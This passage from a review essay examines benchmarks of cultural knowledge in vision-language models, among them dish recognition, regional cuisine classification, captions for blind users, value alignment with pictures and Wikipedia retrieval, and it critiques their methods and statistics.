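All these scores are from 2024, and nobody seems to have published FoodieQA results for the models of 2025 and 2026. The project's repository still lists only the original results. Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025) cite FoodieQA in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, but tested GPT-5 on two similar benchmarks rather than this one. New scores would be harder to trust because the photographs have been available to researchers since 2024, and copies may have spread despite the restrictions on access. Testing models on new photographs of the same dishes would be a good check.

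Among newer tests, *myFoodQA* (Shin Thant Phyo, Pyae Linn and colleagues, 2025) is the closest in form to FoodieQA. It has 2,485 questions about 20 dishes from Myanmar, divided into the same multi-image, single-image and text tasks. Models again did well on text and much worse on images. Some of the pictures come from the web, so the test lacks FoodieQA's protection against contamination.

Dish recognition has improved since GPT-4o. For *DiningBench*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 29 models to identify dishes in customers' photographs from the Chinese delivery and review platform Meituan, choosing from eight names. The wrong options came from the same section of the restaurant's menu. GPT-4o scored 65.3%, GPT-5 70.2% and Gemini 3 Flash 81.8%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The open-weight Qwen3-VL-30B matched GPT-4o with 65.4%, so the wide gap between open and closed models in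 FoodieQA's table is out of date. Gemini's lead may be somewhat inflated, because the team used Gemini models to choose the wrong options and filter the questions. About two thirds of the dishes are Chinese.

*CulturalMenuBench*, published in September 2026, uses 587 dishes from the recipe site MeishiChina to test whether models can identify a dish's regional cuisine as well as recognise the dish. On ordinary four-option questions, such as matching a picture to a list of ingredients, the leading models scored 94–97%. Zeng and colleagues then showed eight models a Chinese dish, or photographs of someone cooking it, and asked which of four regional cuisines it belonged to. Scores fell to between 38% and 56%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 shared first place, and a version of GPT-5 with more time to reason later reached 57%.

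Seven of the eight models did worse with cooking photographs than with photographs of the finished dish, even though the cooking photographs were expected to help because technique is part of what distinguishes cuisines. FoodieQA's lack of cooking photographs may therefore matter less than its critics think.

Zeng and colleagues describe the drop as a failure to apply knowledge, and compare the models' 56% with 69% for people. But the 69% is a majority vote of five annotators on 100 questions. Individually, the annotators scored between 55% and 65%, averaging 61%. Most were chosen for their knowledge of particular cuisines, and the best models did about as well as one such person. Assigning a dish to a cuisine from a photograph is hard for people too, and the borders between cuisines are not always clear.

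The paper's claim that the models' errors look like random guessing is also doubtful. Models with partial knowledge might be expected to confuse related cuisines, such as Sichuan and Hunan. Only 10–22% of the tested models' errors were of this kind, and the paper gives a rate of 18% for random errors. However, it also says that each question had at least one wrong option from a related cuisine. In that case, random errors should land on a related cuisine about a third of the time, so the models' errors, which did so less often, are not random.

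The models averaged 78% on Sichuan dishes, 30% on Shandong dishes and 19% on Anhui dishes, though the set has only seven dishes from Anhui. Sichuan dishes are often red with chilli oil, and on these questions the colour alone is a strong clue to the right answer. Sichuan food was no easier than the rest in FoodieQA's multi-image task, where all four dishes could be red with chilli.

Zeng and colleagues repeated the naming probe with much better models, which is the most useful part of their work for FoodieQA. They first removed words that gave away the cuisine from 20 of the 189 names, then compared the models' answers from pictures with their answers from names.

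| Regional cuisine, same 189 dishes | Picture only (%) | Name only (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 51.3 | 68.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5 | 58.2 | 69.8 | 11.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.8 | 67.2 | 7.4 |

In a related experiment on 177 of the dishes, adding the dish's name to the picture raised scores by 10 to 14 points. Asking the models to identify the dish and reason step by step raised scores by only 1 or 2 points. GPT-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus both reached 67.8% with the name and the picture, slightly less than with the name alone on the full set, so the picture added little once they had the name.

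This makes the result for the Yi models much more convincing, because the gain also appears two years later in models from several companies, and place names in the dish names can't explain most of it. It is still unclear whether the models fail to recognise the dish or the photograph leaves too many possibilities open, though both probably happen. Even with the dish names, the models put about three dishes in ten in the wrong cuisine.

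## Other tests of culture in vision-language models

FoodieQA covers the food of one country. Hershcovich has also co-authored tests of VLMs' knowledge of festivals, banknotes and buildings from around the world, and a study of whether pictures change the values expressed in a model's answers. Scores on these tests are often as hard to interpret as FoodieQA's, because a model can do well with little knowledge of the culture.

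### Captions for pairs of pictures

By early 2024, researchers had tried GPT-4V, then OpenAI's newest vision model, on cultural images only in a few case studies. Cao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Visual Culture Awareness in GPT-4V*, tested it on MaRVL, an older dataset in Chinese, Tamil, Swahili, Indonesian and Turkish. Native speakers had chosen MaRVL's pictures and written sentences about pairs of them. GPT-4V had to decide whether each sentence was true.

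The paper reports an average accuracy of 67.4% for GPT-4V, although the model's scores in the five languages average 66.8%. The best earlier model scored 58.9%, and guessing would score 50%. GPT-4V did best in Chinese (71.8%) and Turkish (69.1%), and worse in Indonesian (65.2%), Swahili (64.8%) and Tamil (63.0%). With more than 1,000 questions per language, the improvement over earlier models is too large to be luck.

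But the test measures language skills as well as cultural knowledge. The team wrote the instructions in the same language as the sentences, so GPT-4V may have done badly in Tamil because it reads Tamil badly. Many of the sentences also don't require cultural knowledge. One Chinese sentence, for example, is about whether anybody is in the dining room in either picture. MaRVL had been public since 2021, and the authors admit that GPT-4V may have been trained on it.

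GPT-4V then wrote its own captions for 429 pairs of pictures, and 108 native speakers each compared a few of these captions with the human-written ones from MaRVL. They preferred GPT-4V's caption in 52.7% of cases and the human one in 15.9%, and rated both good or both bad in the rest. Cao and colleagues concluded that GPT-4V surpasses people at writing cultural captions. This conclusion was unfair to the people, because many of them had only described differences between two pictures for a true-or-false test. For the dining rooms, GPT-4V contrasted a modern room with a traditional Chinese one, which is more informative, but it was responding to a different request. Even so, its captions averaged only 3.8 out of 7 for cultural relevance, against 3.0 for the human ones.

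In a third experiment, GPT-4V chose which of the five cultures a pair of pictures belonged to. It was right 84.3% of the time in the Chinese part of the test. But telling China from Turkey is much easier than telling the Chinese provinces of Jiangsu and Fujian apart.

### Captions for blind users

Some blind people use VLMs to find out what is in front of them. *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations* (Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 60 people with visual impairments about whether they wanted cultural information in captions. On average, they rated this information 4.1 out of 5 for helpfulness and 3.9 for importance. They tended to prefer short captions.

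The researchers then paid 165 people to find pictures related to their own culture in VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people. They could also suggest better captions, and nearly all did. The researchers kept a picture only if at least two people had chosen it, which left 324 pictures from 60 cultures. That is about five per culture, too few to compare one culture with another.

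Six VLMs captioned the pictures, and the team had people judge the captions for 100 of the pictures. The judges rated captions from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best models in the study, as accurate more than 90% of the time, but they preferred the human captions with cultural detail to those of every model. However, the team had told them to treat a caption as bad if it didn't reflect the culture in the picture, which favoured captions that people had written for that purpose. The judges also had to imagine describing the picture to a visually impaired friend, so the study doesn't show what blind users would prefer.

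Automatic metrics did not always agree with people's preferences. CIDEr, for example, scores a caption by how closely its words and phrases match those in human captions. Asking GPT-4o for a culture-aware caption lowered its CIDEr score against the human cultural captions from 99.8 to 72.8, and Gemini's fell from 88.8 to 34.1. But people preferred the captions from the cultural prompt for four of the six models. Length may explain the disagreement, because the models padded these captions with phrases such as "hinting at the drink's cultural origin". Blind users who like short captions might have minded the padding more than the judges did.

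Karamolegkou and colleagues also found that the closed models could identify matcha and kimchi, partly by reading the text on packages, which is easier than recognising an unlabelled dish. But the models confused Bahraini, Jordanian and Egyptian banknotes, a serious mistake when the user can't check the answer.

A follow-up, *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, 87% of whom used or would use AI as a visual assistant. A major complaint was inaccurate information that they struggled to verify. The team also had nine open-weight models caption the 324 cultural pictures, and scored them with a metric that compares each caption with both the picture and human captions. Five models scored about the same as on ordinary VizWiz photographs, while LLaVA-v1.6,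 Molmo and PaliGemma scored 20 to 26 points lower.

The team then read 100 captions from the two best models. About a third were accurate but generic, even though both models had scored well. One picture in the paper shows a South Korean 500-won coin with a red-crowned crane. The model described "an elegant coin featuring a bird in flight" with inscriptions that hint at its cultural significance. This description would not tell a blind shopper the coin's currency or value.

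### Do pictures change a model's values?

In *Beyond Words*, Yadav, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied cultural values rather than the cultural knowledge needed to recognise a coin. They used questions from the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries. One question is whether being a housewife is just as fulfilling as working for pay.

The team tested three versions of LLaVA, an open-weight VLM, with 13, 34 and 72 billion parameters. In one condition, the prompt described the model as someone from a particular country. In the other, the team gave the model a picture of something from that country, such as a festival or a landmark, and asked it to guess the country before answering. The test covered ten countries, with pictures from eight categories for each.

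The researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers with the shares of real respondents who chose them:

similarity = (1/N) × Σ (1 − JSD(P_model, P_survey))

N is the number of questions, and JSD measures how far apart two distributions are, with 0 meaning they are identical. If 70% of a country's respondents agree with a statement, the model does best by giving "agree" a probability of 70%, not 100%. The table shows the paper's scores averaged over the ten countries.

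| LLaVA version | Country named | Picture shown |
|---|---|---|
| 13B | 0.570 | 0.572 |
| 34B | 0.690 | 0.700 |
| 72B | 0.653 | 0.665 |

Pictures worked about as well as names, and no country's score changed by more than 0.03. Scores on individual topics changed much more. With the 13B model, pictures raised the similarity for China by 44% on social values and lowered it by 31% on gender and LGBTQ questions. Yadav and colleagues conclude that pictures can improve cultural sensitivity in some domains, but the gains and losses mostly cancel out. They also point out that the largest model wasn't the best. Size isn't the only difference between the versions, though, because each contains a different language model.

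The main problem is that the team kept only pictures whose country LLaVA could already identify, so a picture was in effect another way of naming the country. The comparison also has no condition without a country cue, so we can't tell from it whether either cue brought the answers closer to the country's own. Irawan and colleagues found that even a crude country cue, a distracting flag in the picture, sharply reduced VLMs' accuracy on cultural questions.

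In a second experiment, the team used family photographs from richer and poorer countries and concluded that models align better with the richer ones. Averaged over the 15 topics, switching from names to photographs worked better for the richer group by 1 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model. This difference is small compared with the changes on single topics, which reached 34%. The richer group also included upper-middle-income countries such as Brazil and China.

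*ValueGround* (2026) calls *Beyond Words* the closest earlier work but uses pictures differently. *ValueGround* names the country and asks the question in words, then presents the answer options as two pictures that differ as little as possible. The model therefore has to recognise a value in a picture, which *Beyond Words* didn't require.

### Giving the model an encyclopedia article

FoodieQA's naming experiment suggested that models often have relevant knowledge but fail to connect it to a photograph. *RAVENEA* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tried another way to help them, retrieval augmentation with Wikipedia. Jiaang Li, one of its joint first authors, also worked on FoodieQA.

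The team took 1,868 pictures from two existing datasets, one with multiple-choice questions and one with captions. They come from China, India, Indonesia, Korea, Mexico, Nigeria, Russia and Spain, and 402 of them show food. GPT-4o wrote a detailed caption for each picture, and a keyword search used it to find ten articles in the English Wikipedia. For each article, annotators then answered three questions:

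- Is it about the same country as the picture?
- Is it about the same kind of topic?
- Does the picture or caption explicitly show or mention its subject?

The answers combine into a relevance score from −3 to 3. Annotators could also add an article the search had missed, and did so for about 26% of the Mexican pictures and 20% of the Korean ones, but for none of the Russian or Spanish ones. The search probably worked less well for Mexico and Korea, although some annotators may have looked harder.

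Next, the team trained a retriever, the part of the system that picks the article. They started from CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, so that a similarity score can show how well a picture and an article match. The training objective has three parts. The first raises the scores of relevant articles and lowers those of irrelevant ones. The second compares them in pairs:

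loss = max(0, δ − (s₁ − s₂))

Here s₁ is the score of a relevant article, s₂ the score of an irrelevant one, and δ the lead the relevant one should have. If δ were 0.2 and the scores were 0.5 and 0.4, the loss would be 0.1, and it would fall to zero once the lead reached 0.2. The third part is meant to stop the articles' representations from becoming too alike. As printed, though, its formula would make a picture's scores for all its articles more alike, which works against the other two parts.

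Even so, the top-ranked article was relevant 72% of the time after training, up from 61% with standard CLIP. Seventeen VLMs then answered the test questions with and without the first 256 words of that article.

| Accuracy on questions (%) | No article | Standard CLIP | Trained CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 67.1 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.8 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 42.6 | 67.0 | 69.4 |
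| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 66.0 | 69.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 71.3 | 78.5 | 81.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 62.7 | 44.5 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.3 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.6 | 83.3 | 86.1 |

The average gain was 6.2 points, but the median was only 2.9. Qwen3-VL-2B, Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2.5-VL-7B account for more than two thirds of the total gain. Their scores without an article were suspiciously low (Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 10 points behind the smaller 3B version), so perhaps they had trouble with the test's format and the longer prompt happened to help.

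A control experiment makes this less likely. Li and colleagues gave 12 of the models Wikipedia articles about unrelated countries, and the models' average fell from 66.0% to 60.6%. Phi-4-Multimodal got slightly worse and Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by only one point. So the content of the article mattered. But small models didn't always benefit from an article, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B did much worse with one than without.

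Standard CLIP, which used none of the new annotations, produced most of the average gain. Training on the annotations added 1.4 points, or about three questions, since the scores imply a test set of about 209. GPT-4.1's fall from 86.6% to 86.1% amounts to one question. The team suggests that large models gain little because they already contain much of Wikipedia's information. This is plausible, and the strongest models also had fewer mistakes left to correct.

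An article can be relevant without containing the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which square a cathedral stands in. The excerpt from the article mentions the cathedral in Oviedo, Spain, but not the square. It could still help a model that can name the square once the city is identified. Retrieval also requires recognition, because the retriever has to match the picture to a suitable article.

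The paper also reports that models did worse on questions about Nigeria and Indonesia, and that their scores on Spain differed by up to 50 points. With roughly 30 questions per country, a typical score has a margin of error of about 16 points, so ranking the cultures reliably would require more questions.

### RegionScore

The same 17 models also wrote captions, which are harder to mark. The team gave human judges captions for ten pictures and found that standard metrics didn't agree with their choices. They therefore introduced RegionScore:

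RegionScore = (1/n) × Σ Rᵢ

Here n is the number of pictures, and Rᵢ is 1 if the caption for picture i contains the right country's name or adjective, such as "China" or "Chinese", and 0 otherwise. Retrieval with the trained CLIP raised the average from 57.5% to 68.8%, a gain of between five and six captions out of about 49.

Suppose that a photograph shows *zongzi*, the sticky-rice dumplings that people eat at the Dragon Boat Festival. These invented captions would score as follows:

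| Caption | RegionScore |
|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese food on a plate. | 1 |
| A Chinese wedding cake wrapped in leaves. | 1 |
| Sticky-rice dumplings in bamboo leaves for the Dragon Boat Festival. | 0 |

RegionScore measures reasonably well whether a model names the right country, and Li and colleagues intend it to complement other metrics. But it doesn't measure how well the model understands the picture, so a false caption can get full marks even when the best caption gets zero.

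Retrieval makes it easier for a model to name the country. The prompt told models to include the country's name, and the version with an article repeated the instruction. The article in the paper's example begins "Architecture of Nigeria", so a model could copy the name from it. Repeating the instruction doesn't seem to be enough by itself to raise RegionScore, since unrelated articles lowered it.

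For the 13 models with published scores, three other metrics fell with the trained retriever, including CIDEr, which dropped from 22.2 to 8.5. A fourth hardly changed. The human judgements agreed better with RegionScore than with any of these, but they covered only ten pictures, which is too few to settle which metric to trust.

### What cultural theory would add

Hershcovich and Jiaang Li also contributed to a position paper on what such tests leave out, *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn from Cultural Theory* (Yadav, Tilton and colleagues, 2025). The team looked at 35 papers and found that many didn't base their categories or methods on any theory of how images convey meaning.

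Their main example is a CVQA photograph of a Filipino rice cake. CVQA is the dataset that supplied *RAVENEA*'s questions. The existing questions cover the cake's name and when people usually sell it. The authors would also ask who prepares or eats it, whether it has religious significance, and whether people make it at home or buy it from a stall.

They borrow a distinction from the critic Roland Barthes between what an image literally shows and what it suggests to people who share a culture. In a pasta advertisement, tomatoes, a net bag and the colours of the Italian flag suggest "Italianness". A hand gesture that means "OK" in the United States can be an insult in Brazil. A model that correctly names the objects in such images may still not understand what the images mean.

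The authors propose five areas for better tests to cover: who defines the culture, how people make and use objects, what those objects symbolise, how different viewers interpret them, and how their meanings change over time. They want members of a culture to help write the questions and judge the answers. FoodieQA did this in part by using regional annotators.

The paper doesn't try any of its proposals on a model, and they are harder to turn into good tests than they sound. In one suggested task, a model is given a picture of a white dove and chooses between "A white bird in flight" and "A dove symbolising peace at the peace rally". If the symbolic caption is always correct, a model can choose it from the wording alone. Yadav and colleagues also question whether making models more culturally competent is always good, since it can require more training data from the communities concerned.
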